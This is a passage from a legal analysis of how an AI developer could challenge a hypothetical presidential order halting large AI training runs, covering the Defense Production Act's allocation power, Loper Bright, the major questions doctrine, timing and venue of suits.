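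The tariff litigation supports the more permissive view. The Court of International Trade reviewed Trump's tariffs even though the Administrative Procedure Act does not cover the president. In February 2026 the Supreme Court asked whether IEEPA authorized the tariffs, without requiring the importers to identify a specific prohibition. The precedent does not fit a developer's case perfectly, because Congress has given the trade court its own jurisdiction over tariff cases.

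*Dalton* helps the government more. Under it, courts cannot review how a President uses discretion that a statute commits to him, and section 101(a) of the Defense Production Act lets him allocate as he thinks necessary or appropriate. A developer should therefore argue that the allocation power doesn't include a halt, or that the President acted without the findings section 101(b) requires, rather than that the halt was an unwise use of the power. Even the strict test allows a claim that the President violated a specific prohibition, such as the bar on acting without those findings.

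### When to sue

A developer does not have to break the rule before suing. In *Abbott Laboratories v. Gardner* (1967), the Supreme Court let drug companies challenge a labeling rule before anyone enforced it, because they had to choose between expensive compliance and the risk of prosecution. A developer would face the same choice. At the $2 per chip per hour assumed earlier, complying would cost a developer with a cluster of 100,000 chips $4.8 million a day if it had no other use for them.

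A developer could still sue too early. Before Commerce writes its rules, the government would argue that nobody knows who will get an exception. Afterward, it would argue that the developer should apply for one first. In a suit under the Administrative Procedure Act, *Darby v. Cisneros* (1993) limits the second argument. A challenger has to finish an agency's appeals process only if a statute or rule requires it, and a rule can require it only if the agency suspends its decision during the appeal. Commerce would therefore have to let training continue during any appeal it required by rule.

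Waiting for a penalty is riskier. A developer could argue in a prosecution that the rule was invalid, but its executives would risk prison. Companies in that position tend to settle. FedEx paid $370,000 after Commerce accused it of export violations in 2011, and $500,000 after more accusations in 2017. Both times it gave up its right to challenge the settlement in court. When it sued about a year after the second settlement, it could challenge only Commerce's general policy.

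A restriction can also end before a court rules on it. The government lifted the restriction on Fable 5 seven days after Legion sued, leaving Legion nothing to win. In the tariff litigation, nearly nine months passed between the trade court's ruling in May 2025 and the Supreme Court's decision, even though the justices had agreed to expedite the case. The model order lasts 12 months. Judges sometimes decide an expired dispute if it is likely to recur and always ends too soon for review, but the developer would already have lost a year of development.

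If the order rests on IEEPA, the developer might also challenge the declaration of emergency. Courts have been very reluctant to second-guess whether an emergency exists. In the tariff case, the government claimed that the declaration was unreviewable, and three justices cited that claim as a reason to doubt that Congress had given the President so much power. The Court decided the case without settling whether the declaration was reviewable. A more promising argument is that, even if the emergency exists, the order does not deal with it. The Court of International Trade ruled against the drug-trafficking tariffs because they did not deal with the threat Trump had declared. The Defense Production Act currently requires no declaration of emergency, so a developer challenging a halt under that statute would have no declaration to attack.

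### Where to sue

Challengers to the tariffs made the same legal argument in two courts, with opposite results. Two small businesses, one of them Learning Resources, sued in the federal district court in Washington. The judge refused to transfer the case to the Court of International Trade, which has exclusive jurisdiction over cases arising from tariff laws, and granted a preliminary injunction. Five other small businesses and 12 states sued in the trade court. The Supreme Court held that IEEPA did not authorize the tariffs, so the plaintiffs in the trade court won, but it ordered the dismissal of the first case because the district court had no jurisdiction.

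The model order restricts training and access, not imports, so a challenge belongs in a district court. That could change if the President also blocked imports of AI chips. The trade court also has exclusive jurisdiction over embargoes, except those that protect public health or safety. An import ban meant to prevent an AI catastrophe might fall within that exception, so a careful challenger would file in both courts and let them decide which has jurisdiction. A claim for compensation, like the one the gold mine owners brought, would go to the Court of Federal Claims.

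Federal law lets a plaintiff sue federal officials in the district where the plaintiff is based, where the officials work or where the main events happened. A California company challenging clause 3 would probably sue in California to avoid the D.C. Circuit's rulings on export controls, which bind every district judge in Washington. A state might prefer Texas, which is in the Fifth Circuit. That appeals court had let states bring ultra vires claims against agencies directly to it, and after the Supreme Court reversed it in *NRC v. Texas*, it maintained that it had "faithfully applied" its own precedent. Even there, the challenger should start in a district court, because the Supreme Court noted that no precedent supported starting such a claim in an appeals court.

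The table assumes that Commerce carries out clauses 1 and 2 under the Defense Production Act and clause 3 under the Export Control Reform Act.

| Clause | Defendant | Claim | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Training ban | Secretary of Commerce | Administrative Procedure Act claim against the rule | Waiting for a binding rule |
| 2. Ban on supplying computing power | Secretary of Commerce | Administrative Procedure Act claim against the rule | Cloud companies have little reason to sue, so a developer must prove it planned a covered run |
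| 3. Ban on foreign access | Secretary of Commerce and the head of the export bureau | Ultra vires claim, with a First Amendment claim | The statute does not specifically prohibit the control |
| 4. Rules and exceptions | Secretary of Commerce | Administrative Procedure Act claim over a refused exception to clause 1 or 2 | Commerce may delay its decision |

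## Reading the statute without deference to the government

A developer that challenges Commerce's rules under the Administrative Procedure Act will argue that the Defense Production Act gives the President no power to ban training. The judge then has to decide what the Defense Production Act means. Until June 2024, the government could have won even if the judge thought another reading was better than the government's.

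### How Chevron would have helped a halt

The old rule came from a 1984 case about air pollution. The Clean Air Act restricted new "stationary sources" of pollution, and the Environmental Protection Agency let states count a whole plant as one source. A company could then add polluting equipment with less scrutiny if it cut emissions from other equipment at the plant. The Supreme Court upheld the agency in *Chevron U.S.A. v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, and courts turned the opinion into a two-step test.

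At step one, the judge asked whether Congress had directly addressed the precise question. If it had, its answer settled the case. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the judge moved to step two and had to accept any permissible reading by the agency, even if she would have read the words differently. The agency could reverse its position and still get deference.

If Commerce had issued clause 1 of the model order in 2023, as a directive under the Defense Production Act, the judge at step one would have looked for a sign that Congress had considered whether a President may "allocate" a data centre by forbidding one use of it. The judge would probably have found none. At step two, Commerce would have needed only a reasonable argument, and it could have based one on the Korean War order that banned color television sets.

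Chevron deference had limits even before the Supreme Court ended it in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). In that case, Chief Justice Roberts listed the exceptions that had accumulated over 40 years. Courts mostly deferred to rules that an agency had issued after public comment, so a hurried temporary ban might not have qualified. The justices had been inconsistent about deferring on statutes with criminal penalties, such as the Defense Production Act. They had also withheld deference on questions of deep economic and political significance, and had not deferred under Chevron since 2016. Lower courts still had to apply Chevron, so it would have helped a halt most there.

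### The herring boats and section 706

*Loper Bright* also began with a Commerce Department rule. Federal law lets fishery managers require boats to carry observers who collect data. Congress made boat owners pay for the observers in three situations, none of which covered the Atlantic herring fleet. In 2020 the National Marine Fisheries Service, part of Commerce, made herring boat owners pay for some observers anyway. It estimated the cost at up to $710 a day, which could cut an owner's annual returns by up to 20%.

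Several family businesses sued. The D.C. Circuit found that the statute was not "wholly unambiguous" about who should pay and deferred to the agency. The First Circuit upheld the same rule in a companion case. The Supreme Court took both cases solely to reconsider Chevron, overruled it, and sent the cases back without deciding who should pay the observers.

Roberts relied on section 706 of the Administrative Procedure Act, which tells the reviewing court to "decide all relevant questions of law". The same section requires judges to review an agency's policy choices and findings of fact deferentially, but it has no such requirement for questions of law. Roberts also rejected Chevron's assumption that Congress means the agency to resolve whatever a statute leaves unclear, because many ambiguities are accidental. He wrote that a reading is "not permissible" if it is not the best one, because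 every statute has a single best meaning, fixed when Congress enacts it.

A judge reviewing the model order would therefore ask what Congress meant by "allocate" in 1950. Under *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944), she could still find Commerce's view persuasive, depending on how thorough, well reasoned and consistent it is. An agency's view counts for more if the agency adopted it soon after Congress passed the law and has kept to it since, or if it rests on facts the agency knows well. Commerce could help the judge understand how a cloud company divides chips among customers, but it has no special knowledge of what "allocate" means, and an interpretation it first announced along with the halt would have no record of consistency.

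Despite the urgency of wartime, the Supreme Court in *Davies Warehouse Co. v. Bowles* (1944) rejected the federal price administrator's view of what counted as a "public utility", partly because that view had not yet become settled practice.

Agencies still win a good share of these cases. Wagner, a lawyer who surveyed the rulings in a slide presentation, found no surge in defeats. One of his examples is *American Gas Association v. Department of Energy* (2025), in which a divided D.C. Circuit panel relied on Skidmore in ruling for the department. He adds that dramatic changes of policy could be harder to impose, and a halt would be an extremely dramatic change.

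Courts normally judge an agency's action only on the grounds the agency gave at the time. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Environmental Defense Fund v. EPA* (2026) describes a D.C. Circuit opinion in which Judge Henderson suggested that this limit may not apply to pure questions of statutory meaning. If she is right, Justice Department lawyers could also defend a hastily written halt with a reading of the statute that Commerce never mentioned.

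*Loper Bright* left in place older rulings that upheld specific agency actions under *Chevron*, and a court's reliance on *Chevron* is not by itself a reason to overrule them. This is less help in defending a halt under the power to allocate, because the main rulings on that power, such as *Steuart*, predate *Chevron*. It helps Commerce more on clause 3, because the government could cite it if a developer argued that the D.C. Circuit's export control rulings were out of date.

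Courts sometimes uphold an agency's interpretation of a statute even without deferring to it. In 2023 the D.C. Circuit accepted an energy regulator's interpretation of a power statute as reasonable under *Chevron*. The Supreme Court sent the case back after *Loper Bright*. According to the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, the D.C. Circuit reconsidered the case without *Chevron* in September 2025 and upheld the same interpretation as "the best view of the statute".

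### When Congress leaves the choice to the executive

The best reading of a statute may be that Congress gave the executive a choice. Roberts described three ways Congress can do this, and the Defense Production Act contains something like each of them.

| What Congress lets the executive do | Example in *Loper Bright* | Defense Production Act |
|---|---|---|
| Define a term | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission defines a "substantial safety hazard" that companies must report | The President may designate a "critical technology" |
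| Fill in details | A power to "fill up the details" of a scheme, in an 1825 case | The President may issue regulations he considers appropriate to carry out the Act |
| Act under a flexible word | The Environmental Protection Agency regulates power plants if "appropriate and necessary" | The President allocates as he thinks "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense" |

In such cases the judge still decides how far the agency's power extends and checks that the agency reasoned properly within those limits. In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), for example, the Supreme Court held that the EPA could not find it "appropriate" to regulate power plants while ignoring the cost.

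Whether a statute grants discretion can decide the case. The Office of Congressional Workplace Rights' *Loper Bright in Action* (2025) contrasts two appeals court rulings. In *Mayfield*, the Fifth Circuit found that Congress had given the Labor Department some discretion over which salaried workers are exempt from overtime pay, and upheld its rule. In *Moctezuma-Reyes*, the Sixth Circuit found no such grant in a deportation law with an "exceptional and extremely unusual hardship" standard, and interpreted the standard itself.

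The President's power to designate critical technologies would help the government with clause 2. If he designated frontier AI, the computing power that cloud companies supply for developing it would more easily count as a "service" under the Act. But Congress did not give anyone the power to define "allocate". The power to issue regulations covers details, such as how Commerce counts operations or how a company applies for an exception, and a ban on training would be hard to describe as a detail.

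The government's best claim to discretion is the phrase "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense." Because of its position in the sentence, the phrase covers only the manner, conditions and extent of the President's allocation of materials, services and facilities. A judge should therefore not second-guess his choice of a threshold of 10^27 rather than 10^26 operations, or his decision to send scarce chips to weapons design rather than to weather forecasting for the Navy. But she has to decide for herself whether a ban is an allocation at all.

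The government would respond by citing *Federal Energy Administration v. Algonquin SNG* (1976), in which the Supreme Court let the President charge licence fees on imported oil. The law allowed him to take such action "as he deems necessary" to adjust imports, broad wording that the Court found missing from IEEPA. But that law let the President choose the action, whereas in section 101(a) Congress chose the action and let him set the terms.

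The Act defines "national defense," so the judge would interpret that definition too. Whether a model trained above the threshold could bring down a power grid is a factual prediction, and courts defer much more to the executive on such predictions.

### When the President himself does the reading

*Loper Bright* interprets a statute about agencies, and the President is not an agency. The government would therefore argue that the decision does not govern a halt he imposes directly. Trade law gives this argument some support. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional and Presidential Authority to Impose Import Tariffs*, the Federal Circuit has traditionally upheld the President's use of tariff statutes unless he "clearly misconstrues" their scope. The report adds that some litigants and commentators question whether this approach can survive the Supreme Court's recent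 decisions.

There is a strong argument that courts would exercise independent judgment about a statute's meaning even without the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. In *Loper Bright* (2024), Chief Justice Roberts traced the practice to *Marbury v. Madison* (1803) and to nineteenth-century rulings on the views of department heads, and wrote that section 706 of the Act codified it.

*Learning Resources* is even better evidence, because the importers were challenging the President's own orders. The six justices who joined Part II-B interpreted "regulate" using a dictionary, the neighboring words and Congress's practice in other laws. They gave the President's view no extra weight for being his. The law firm Venable (2026) sees the ruling and *Loper Bright* as part of a trend toward curbing executive power, with the Court skeptical at least where the power belongs to Congress in the first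 instance. A ban on domestic training would fit that description, since Congress has the power to regulate interstate commerce.

Lower courts have not settled how much deference the president should get. After *Learning Resources*, Trump imposed a 10% global tariff under section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which Congress wrote for "large and serious" balance-of-payments deficits. In May 2026 a divided Court of International Trade held that he had misread that term and exceeded his authority. The majority thought his reading would allow tariffs whenever any international economic indicator looked bad, according to Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). The dissenting judge thought the majority had unduly constrained presidential discretion, according to Baker McKenzie (2026).

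On 11 June the Federal Circuit let the government keep collecting the tariff during its appeal. According to the metals trade association MSCI, the appeals court said the trade court's reading "may be incorrect". The Procurement Lawyer's *IEEPA Tariffs Struck Down, Replacement Tariffs Expired* (2026) described the ruling as still suspended that fall. A final decision could clarify whether "clearly misconstrues" is still the test, but it would bind only courts under the Federal Circuit, and a challenge to the model order belongs in an ordinary district court.

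A President can also win without special deference. In August 2026 the trade court upheld Trump's decision to end the tariff exemption for small parcels from China, Mexico and Canada. The court held that IEEPA lets him withdraw a trade "privilege" but not impose a new tariff, according to The Daily Record's *US court backs Trump’s power to close ‘de minimis’ tariff exemption* (2026).

The closest appellate test on a national security statute did not settle whether courts should defer to the government's reading. In March 2025 Trump invoked the Alien Enemies Act of 1798, which applies in a war, invasion or "predatory incursion", against Venezuelans he said belonged to the gang Tren de Aragua. A Fifth Circuit panel interpreted those words itself and ruled that encouraging illegal migration is not the modern equivalent of sending an armed force. Judge Oldham dissented, calling the ruling contrary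 to more than 200 years of precedent on foreign affairs, as WBHM's *Trump cannot use Alien Enemies Act to deport Venezuelan gang members* reports.

The full Fifth Circuit agreed to rehear the case, which vacated the panel's opinion, and in August 2026 it dismissed the appeal for lack of jurisdiction (Fifth Circuit, 2026). Neither side can now cite a Fifth Circuit ruling on how far judges should defer to a President's reading of that Act.

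The model order avoids much of this dispute because Commerce writes the binding rules. For clauses 1 and 2, section 709 of the Defense Production Act leaves judicial review in place, so a judge would apply section 706 of the Administrative Procedure Act and *Loper Bright* directly. The government might argue that Commerce is only passing on the President's reading, but the rule would still be an agency rule. If the President bypassed Commerce, *Learning Resources* suggests that a judge would read the Defense Production Act in much the same way.

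For clause 3, the best reading may not be enough, because the stricter ultra vires test applies to export controls.

### Is a ban on training an "allocation" of "facilities"?

Suppose a developer owns its data centre in Virginia, including the chips. Commerce issues the directive drafted earlier for clause 1, which bars anyone from using a data centre for a training run of more than 10^27 operations. The developer sues, and the judge has to decide whether the directive allocates a facility. The building is plainly a facility under section 702, so the case depends on the meaning of "allocate".

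On the government's reading, allocating a facility means controlling what people use it for. Steel can be divided among factories, but a building stays where it is, so only its use can be allocated. Congress also excluded farms, places of worship and private homes from the definition of facilities, and that exclusion makes most sense if the power covers how owners use their own buildings. Since the President chooses the extent of an allocation, this reading would also let him bar a particular use entirely by allocating no facilities to it.

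The challenger would argue that to allocate is to assign something among competing users or purposes. On that reading, the directive doesn't allocate the data centre, because it forbids one use and leaves the owner free to use the building for anything else or leave it idle.

The meaning of the Act was fixed in 1950, so the judge would want a dictionary from about that time. In *Learning Resources* the Court used a 1979 edition of Black's Law Dictionary for a 1977 statute. Ordinary definitions of "allocate" are roughly to apportion, assign, or set apart for a purpose. "Set apart" gives the government an argument, because a building closed to one use is loosely reserved for others. But under these definitions an allocation needs a recipient or a purpose, and the directive has neither, so the dictionary favors the developer, though it doesn't settle the case.

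**Neighbouring words.** The same sentence of section 101(a) lets the President put some contracts ahead of others, which also means choosing among competing claims. In the next section, on hoarding, Congress wrote that "no person shall accumulate" designated scarce materials beyond reasonable needs. This is stronger evidence, because it shows that Congress knew how to forbid private conduct outright. Congress had also used the word "prohibit" in the Trading with the Enemy Act, the model for IEEPA, years before 1950.

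The developer could also cite *Learning Resources*, where the Court said that a very broad reading of "regulate" would turn the other eight verbs in IEEPA into "wasted ink". By the same reasoning, Congress would hardly have needed a separate rule on hoarding if "allocate" covered any control over the use of any property. The government could fairly reply that wartime statutes contain many overlapping provisions.

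The Act's purpose is to keep the country supplied for its defense, and the directive supplies nothing. The government would reply that Congress later widened "national defense" to include protecting critical infrastructure, so the Act now has a protective purpose as well. That is true, but the amendment widened the reasons for which a President may allocate without changing what "allocate" means.

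Past practice gives the government its strongest argument. The National Production Authority banned color television sets about a year after Congress passed the Act, and *Loper Bright* says such early readings may be especially useful. Commerce's regulations still count an order to stop producing an item as a directive. A judge would have trouble holding that an allocation can never take the form of a prohibition.

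But each of those measures freed a resource for some other use, and Commerce's regulations define an allocation as control of the "distribution" of materials, services or facilities. In *Learning Resources*, the Court also treated the fact that no President had ever found a tariff power in IEEPA as strong evidence that none existed. No President has used the allocation power to stop an activity because its product might be dangerous.

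The government could also go back to the wartime laws and argue that when Congress copied the 1942 wording into the 1950 Act, it adopted the broad meaning the wording had by then. *Learning Resources* makes that argument harder. The Court presumes that Congress adopted an earlier judicial interpretation only if the meaning was well settled, and one opinion from a specialized appeals court was not enough in that tariff case. *Steuart* is a better precedent for the government because it is a Supreme Court decision on nearly the same words. But the developer would respond that if Congress adopted *Steuart* in 1950, it also adopted the Court's caveat about removing a dealer for reasons unrelated to distribution.

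The government's remaining argument is that a President who may set an allocation at any level may set it at zero. In *Learning Resources* the Court rejected a similar argument about tariffs, reasoning that tariffs differ in kind from the powers IEEPA lists. An order that allocates no capacity to training is still an allocation if the capacity goes to someone else, but if it goes to nobody, the developer can argue that the order differs in kind from an allocation.

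The developer would probably win on clause 1. The government's one good argument is past practice, which does not go as far as the government needs. The result does not depend on the major questions doctrine, which matters because Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson, three of the six justices in the *Learning Resources* majority, relied on ordinary interpretation alone. Under Chevron, a judge could have agreed with the developer about the statute's best meaning and still upheld the directive.

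Clause 2 is a closer question. A cloud company distributes computing power among customers, so a cap on what it may supply for one purpose looks much more like an allotment of a service. The government's reading is weakened because the cap doesn't direct the freed computing power to any particular use. If Commerce named a defense program that needed the chips and directed capacity to it, the government would have the better reading. As the clause is drafted, a judge could reasonably rule either way, though the developer's reading is slightly stronger.

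## Deciding whether the halt is a major question

Whether the Defense Production Act authorizes clause 2 of the model order is a close call on the Act's ordinary meaning, so the major questions doctrine could decide the outcome. Under the current test, from the Supreme Court's *West Virginia v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2022), judges first ask whether the executive is claiming a power so consequential, and so unlike any it has used before, that Congress probably did not mean to grant it. If so, a plausible reading of the statute is not enough, and the government must point to "clear congressional authorization".

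### Cases before the doctrine had a name

The Supreme Court first used the name "major questions doctrine" in 2022, according to Venable's *Supreme Court Invalidates IEEPA Tariffs with Justices Split on Major Questions Doctrine* (2026). The Court had rejected large claims of power based on vague wording long before then.

| Case | Words in dispute | Power the agency claimed | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
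| *FDA v. Brown & Williamson* (2000) | "drugs" and "devices" | To regulate, and even ban, tobacco products | The whole tobacco industry |
| *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA* (2014) | "air pollutant" | To require permits for greenhouse gases | Millions of small sources, such as hotels and office buildings |
| *Alabama Association of Realtors v. HHS* (2021) | Measures "necessary to prevent" the spread of disease | To ban evictions nationwide during the pandemic | Nearly $50 billion |
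| *NFIB v. OSHA* (2022) | "safe and healthful working conditions" | To require vaccination or weekly testing | 84 million workers |

The wording of the statutes allowed each agency's reading. Congress had defined drugs to include articles "intended to affect the structure or any function of the body", and nicotine plainly does that. But the Food and Drug Administration had said for decades that it could not regulate cigarettes. Congress had extended the eviction ban once and then declined to extend it again. The workplace safety agency had never imposed a general public health measure in half a century.

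### Coal plants and student loans

*West Virginia* began with the Clean Power Plan, a 2015 rule. Section 111(d) of the Clean Air Act lets the Environmental Protection Agency set emission limits for existing plants, based on the "best system of emission reduction" that has proved workable. The agency had used the section only a handful of times since 1970, and had always based its limits on measures that made a plant run more cleanly. In 2015 it decided that the best system included shifting electricity production from coal to natural gas, wind and solar. It projected that coal's share of the country's electricity would fall from 38% in 2014 to 27% by 2030. No existing coal plant could meet the limits just by running more cleanly, so its owner would have to cut output, pay for cleaner generation elsewhere or buy emission allowances.

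The Supreme Court suspended the EPA's Clean Power Plan in 2016, before it took effect, and the Trump administration repealed it in 2019. The D.C. Circuit then struck down the repeal, which put the agency's power back in dispute. In June 2022 the Supreme Court ruled against the EPA, 6–3.

Chief Justice Roberts gave several reasons for treating the question as major. The agency had found a sweeping new power in an old and little-used section. Its own modeling predicted billions of dollars in compliance costs, the closure of dozens of coal plants and the loss of tens of thousands of jobs. It would decide how much coal the country should burn, although it had admitted in a budget request that projecting trends across the power grid took expertise it had not traditionally needed. Congress had also repeatedly rejected bills to create a similar carbon trading scheme.

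Roberts then looked for clear authorization and found only the word "system", which he called an empty vessel because almost anything could count as a system. He did not decide whether the section covers only measures at individual plants, because it was enough that Congress had not clearly authorized this plan.

In *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), the Supreme Court reviewed a plan to cancel debt owed to the government. The Education Department announced in 2022 that it would cancel up to $10,000 of federal student debt for each borrower with an income below $125,000, and up to $20,000 for those who had received Pell Grants, which go to students in financial need. The plan would have erased about $430 billion of a federal loan portfolio that the Congressional Research Service (2023) puts at $1.6 trillion.

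The department relied on the HEROES Act of 2003, which lets the Secretary of Education "waive or modify" the loan programs' rules when he considers it necessary in connection with a war or national emergency. The emergency was COVID-19. Other law already let the department cancel loans in limited cases, such as a borrower's death, permanent disability or bankruptcy, as Justia's *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023) explains. The department's lawyers had advised that it could not cancel loans across the board but withdrew that advice after the change of administration, according to Wiggin's *Supreme Court Update*.

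Six states sued, and the Court ruled for them, again 6–3. Roberts read "modify" as allowing only modest adjustments and thought the department had written a new program instead. He added that a decision this large would need clear authorization anyway. In SCOTUSblog's summary, the act did not authorize the plan at all, "much less clearly". So the doctrine supported a result Roberts had already reached by ordinary reading, and it would do much the same for clause 1 of the model order.

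### A clear-statement rule or common sense

The justices who accept the major questions doctrine disagree about what it is. Justice Gorsuch treats it as a clear-statement rule, under which judges need explicit wording to read a law as doing something constitutionally sensitive. Courts already apply such rules to laws that would punish past conduct or let people sue a state. Because the Constitution gives lawmaking power to Congress, Gorsuch would require explicit wording before an official exercises an extraordinary share of that power.

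One opinion in the 2026 tariff case traced the major questions doctrine to old disputes over delegated power. In *Kirk v. Nowill* (1786), an English company of knife makers used its broad power from Parliament to regulate its members to seize badly made forks. The judges ruled that it needed express permission to confiscate property. *Ex parte Burnett* (1857) is closer to a halt. An Alabama town with the power to license liquor sales set the license fee at $1,000. The court held that the fee amounted to a ban and that a power to license did not include a power to prohibit. A developer could cite that ruling if Commerce set up a licensing system under clause 4 and then refused every application.

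Justice Barrett explains the doctrine as common sense about how people delegate. In her *Nebraska* concurrence, she imagines a parent who gives a babysitter a credit card and tells her to make sure the children have fun. The babysitter takes them on an overnight trip to an amusement park. The trip is fun, but a sensible person would not think the parent had approved it. Similarly, a reader who knows that the Constitution puts Congress in charge of lawmaking would expect Congress to make the biggest policy decisions itself. On this account, a judge considers the scale of a claimed power as part of a statute's context, but never gives up the most natural reading because of it.

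Gorsuch replied that common sense cannot explain the cases. Nicotine is a drug in everyday speech as well as under the statute, yet the government lost that case. He thinks the babysitter example works only because she is acting on someone else's authority, and the common law already read such authority narrowly. The child's other parent could take the same trip without asking. Barrett answered that he was attacking a straw man.

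The disagreement could determine whether a better-drafted version of clause 2 survives. Suppose Commerce tied the cap to a named defense program and so had a slightly better reading of "allocate" than the developer. Under Barrett's approach, a judge could uphold the cap if that reading was still the most natural one given the scale of the halt. Under Gorsuch's, the judge would have to strike it down unless the authorization was clear.

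### Objections to the doctrine

Justice Kagan, dissenting in *West Virginia*, accused the majority of inventing a special rule and abandoning its usual attention to a statute's text. Lazarus (2024), who writes on environmental law, argues that Congress chose broad words on purpose because it knew it could not foresee every problem. If judges refuse to give those words their full effect, Congress has to pass a second law to grant a power it thought it had already granted.

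Gorsuch uses his history to answer the charge of novelty. He also points out that Congress can seldom take back a power that courts have wrongly given the President, because the President can veto the attempt. That argument has some force for a halt, since the new Congress could not override a veto on Democratic votes alone. Lazarus's objection is weaker for the Defense Production Act than for the Clean Air Act, because Congress has recently renewed the Defense Production Act and could have added a sentence about AI each time.

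A harder problem is the lack of a clear threshold for what counts as major. The Cato Institute's article on the case, also titled *West Virginia v. EPA*, criticizes Roberts for giving lower courts little guidance on this. Gorsuch listed signs from earlier cases. A claim of power is likely to be major if it would settle a matter of great political significance, regulate a significant part of the economy or require billions of dollars in private spending, or intrude on an area that belongs to the states. A judge can use the list to decide which factors to consider, but it doesn't specify how much of each is enough.

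The doctrine may also be losing support. Only three justices relied on it in the tariff case. The law professor Ronald Levin concludes in *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine*, published in The Regulatory Review, that Barrett's support is now nominal at best and that the doctrine may matter less than it once seemed to. Venable still expects lower courts to treat the three justices' opinion as guidance. A trial judge hearing a challenge to the model order would have little choice but to apply the doctrine, because *West Virginia* and *Nebraska* are binding majority rulings.

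### Is the model order major?

**Economic significance.** At the $2 per chip per hour assumed earlier, the computing for a training run at the threshold would cost roughly $556 million. If the halt stopped ten such runs in a year, developers would lose about $5.6 billion worth of planned computing, well short of the eviction ban's $50 billion. Nearly 30 clusters of 100,000 chips would have to stand idle for a year to reach that figure, but developers would use the chips for smaller runs or to answer customers' questions.

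But most of the loss would be income from models that companies never get to train. The Defense Department's measures against Anthropic threatened billions of dollars of that one company's revenue, even though it could still train any model it wanted. Investment in the industry is even larger. In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced plans to invest $500 billion in American data centres over four years. Much of that capacity would stay in use during a halt, but investors are also paying for the next generation of models. The cost of the model order is therefore well above the "billions of dollars" mark, though a judge could not reliably estimate the total.

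The government would struggle to deny the order's political significance. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposed ten-year bar on state AI laws from a budget bill. Polls, petitions and the White House Accord show that people have widely debated the pace of AI since then. Justice Gorsuch has also noted that a President's personal involvement can underline a regulation's importance, and the President would sign this order himself.

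To defend the halt as necessary, the government's lawyers would have to describe superintelligence as a danger to the whole country. The developer would quote that description to show that the question is major. In *West Virginia*, the Court quoted a fact sheet for the same purpose, in which the White House had promised an "aggressive transformation" of the energy industry.

**Lack of precedent.** The government's best precedent is the Korean War ban on color television sets, but a judge could distinguish it because its stated aim was to save scarce materials for other uses. The Court rejected a similar comparison when the Environmental Protection Agency tried to justify shifting production away from coal by citing a 2005 mercury rule that allowed emissions trading. The Court answered that the mercury rule had based its limit on equipment that plants could install.

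The Commerce Department's expertise is the government's best argument. Commerce has administered allocations since the Korean War and controls exports of AI chips, and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests advanced models. It knows far more about computing power than the CDC knew about rental housing. Gorsuch reads Kagan's *West Virginia* dissent as suggesting that the doctrine should apply only when an agency acts outside its expertise, and on that view the halt might not be a major question. The developer would answer that deciding how many chips the Navy needs is different from deciding whether the country should build a technology. In *West Virginia*, the EPA knew a great deal about power plants, but the majority still doubted that it should set coal's share of the nation's electricity.

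Intrusion on the states adds little to the case for treating the halt as a major question. In 2025 California passed a safety law for the largest AI developers, but the model order would leave it in force. States also have no long tradition of licensing computer research.

The government would also argue that the order is modest. It lasts 12 months, directly restricts only a handful of companies, and leaves every existing model and product on sale to Americans. The Clean Power Plan, by contrast, would have closed plants that were already running. The argument about duration is weak because the eviction ban that the Court struck down in August 2021 was due to expire that October. The argument about the number of companies is somewhat stronger. In *Utility Air* and *NFIB* the Court stressed how many people and businesses the rules would cover, and the model order has no comparable reach.

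The developer would reply that a small number of companies can make up most of an important industry, as they did in tobacco. It would also quote a footnote in *West Virginia* that distinguishes a rule that incidentally reduces coal's business from one that directly sets coal's market share. Clause 1 directly sets a ceiling on training. Most judges would probably find clause 1 major, and clause 2 with it, because clause 2 is meant to enforce the same ceiling. If Commerce issued clause 2 alone, to meet a documented shortage of chips for defense, the clause would look much more like ordinary allocation and might fall outside the doctrine.

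### Whether pending AI bills count against the order

In *West Virginia*, Roberts relied on Congress having "considered and rejected" bills similar to the Clean Power Plan, including a 2009 bill to cap carbon emissions. Congress has not considered and rejected a halt on AI training. The AI Kill Switch Act and the Remote Access Security Act are still pending. In September 2025, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal proposed requiring developers to submit their most advanced models to federal testing before release. None of these bills would ban large training runs outright.

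The bills do help the developer show that the question is major. Gorsuch thought the vaccine rule was major partly because Congress and the state legislatures were still debating vaccine mandates when the agency acted, and a judge could likewise treat the AI bills as evidence that the halt would settle a live political dispute. But Gorsuch uses failed bills only to decide whether a question is major, not to interpret the statute the agency relies on. The pending bills therefore don't show that Congress has kept the question for itself, and they wouldn't help a judge interpret "allocate."

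The DPA Modernization Act is the clearest sign that Congress has considered this particular power. The bill would renew the allocation power but would only have a subcommittee study AI. If Congress enacts that version, the developer can argue that lawmakers considered AI and chose not to restrict it.

A President could also damage his own case by asking Congress for the power first. In *FTC v. Bunte Brothers* (1941), the Supreme Court treated an agency's unsuccessful request for new authority as evidence that the agency did not already have it. Justice Gorsuch's argument against the Clean Power Plan cited President Obama's promise to act on climate if Congress would not. If a President announced that he was halting AI training because Congress had failed to do so, the developer could cite that statement against the order.

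### Looking for clear authorization

If the halt is major, the government has to find authorization that is clear as well as plausible. Gorsuch has suggested four things to check:

- where the provision sits in the statute
- how old the statute is and what problem Congress wrote it to solve
- how the executive has read it in the past
- whether the action fits the agency's expertise

Roberts used some of the same facts to decide whether the question was major in the first place, so a lack of precedent can hurt the government twice.

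Section 101(a) of the Defense Production Act does well on the first check because it contains the Act's central power, whereas section 111(d) was a minor part of the Clean Air Act. Commerce's expertise also helps the government. But the Act's focus on supply and the way Presidents have used it both count against the government. The President's discretion over the manner, conditions and extent of an allocation is about as broad as statutory language gets, and Gorsuch thinks broad language fails this test. He wrote in the tariff case that "regulate" could cover almost anything a government does and was therefore not clear enough.

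Congress would not have to use any particular phrase to authorize a halt. Gorsuch thought "tax on imported goods" would have authorized tariffs as well as "tariff" would. A sentence letting the President forbid the use of facilities to develop a dangerous technology would probably be enough, but section 101(a) contains nothing like it. The government's argument under clause 1 would fail here even if a judge thought its reading of "allocate" was reasonable. Its argument under clause 2, where the two sides were nearly even on ordinary meaning, would probably fail too.

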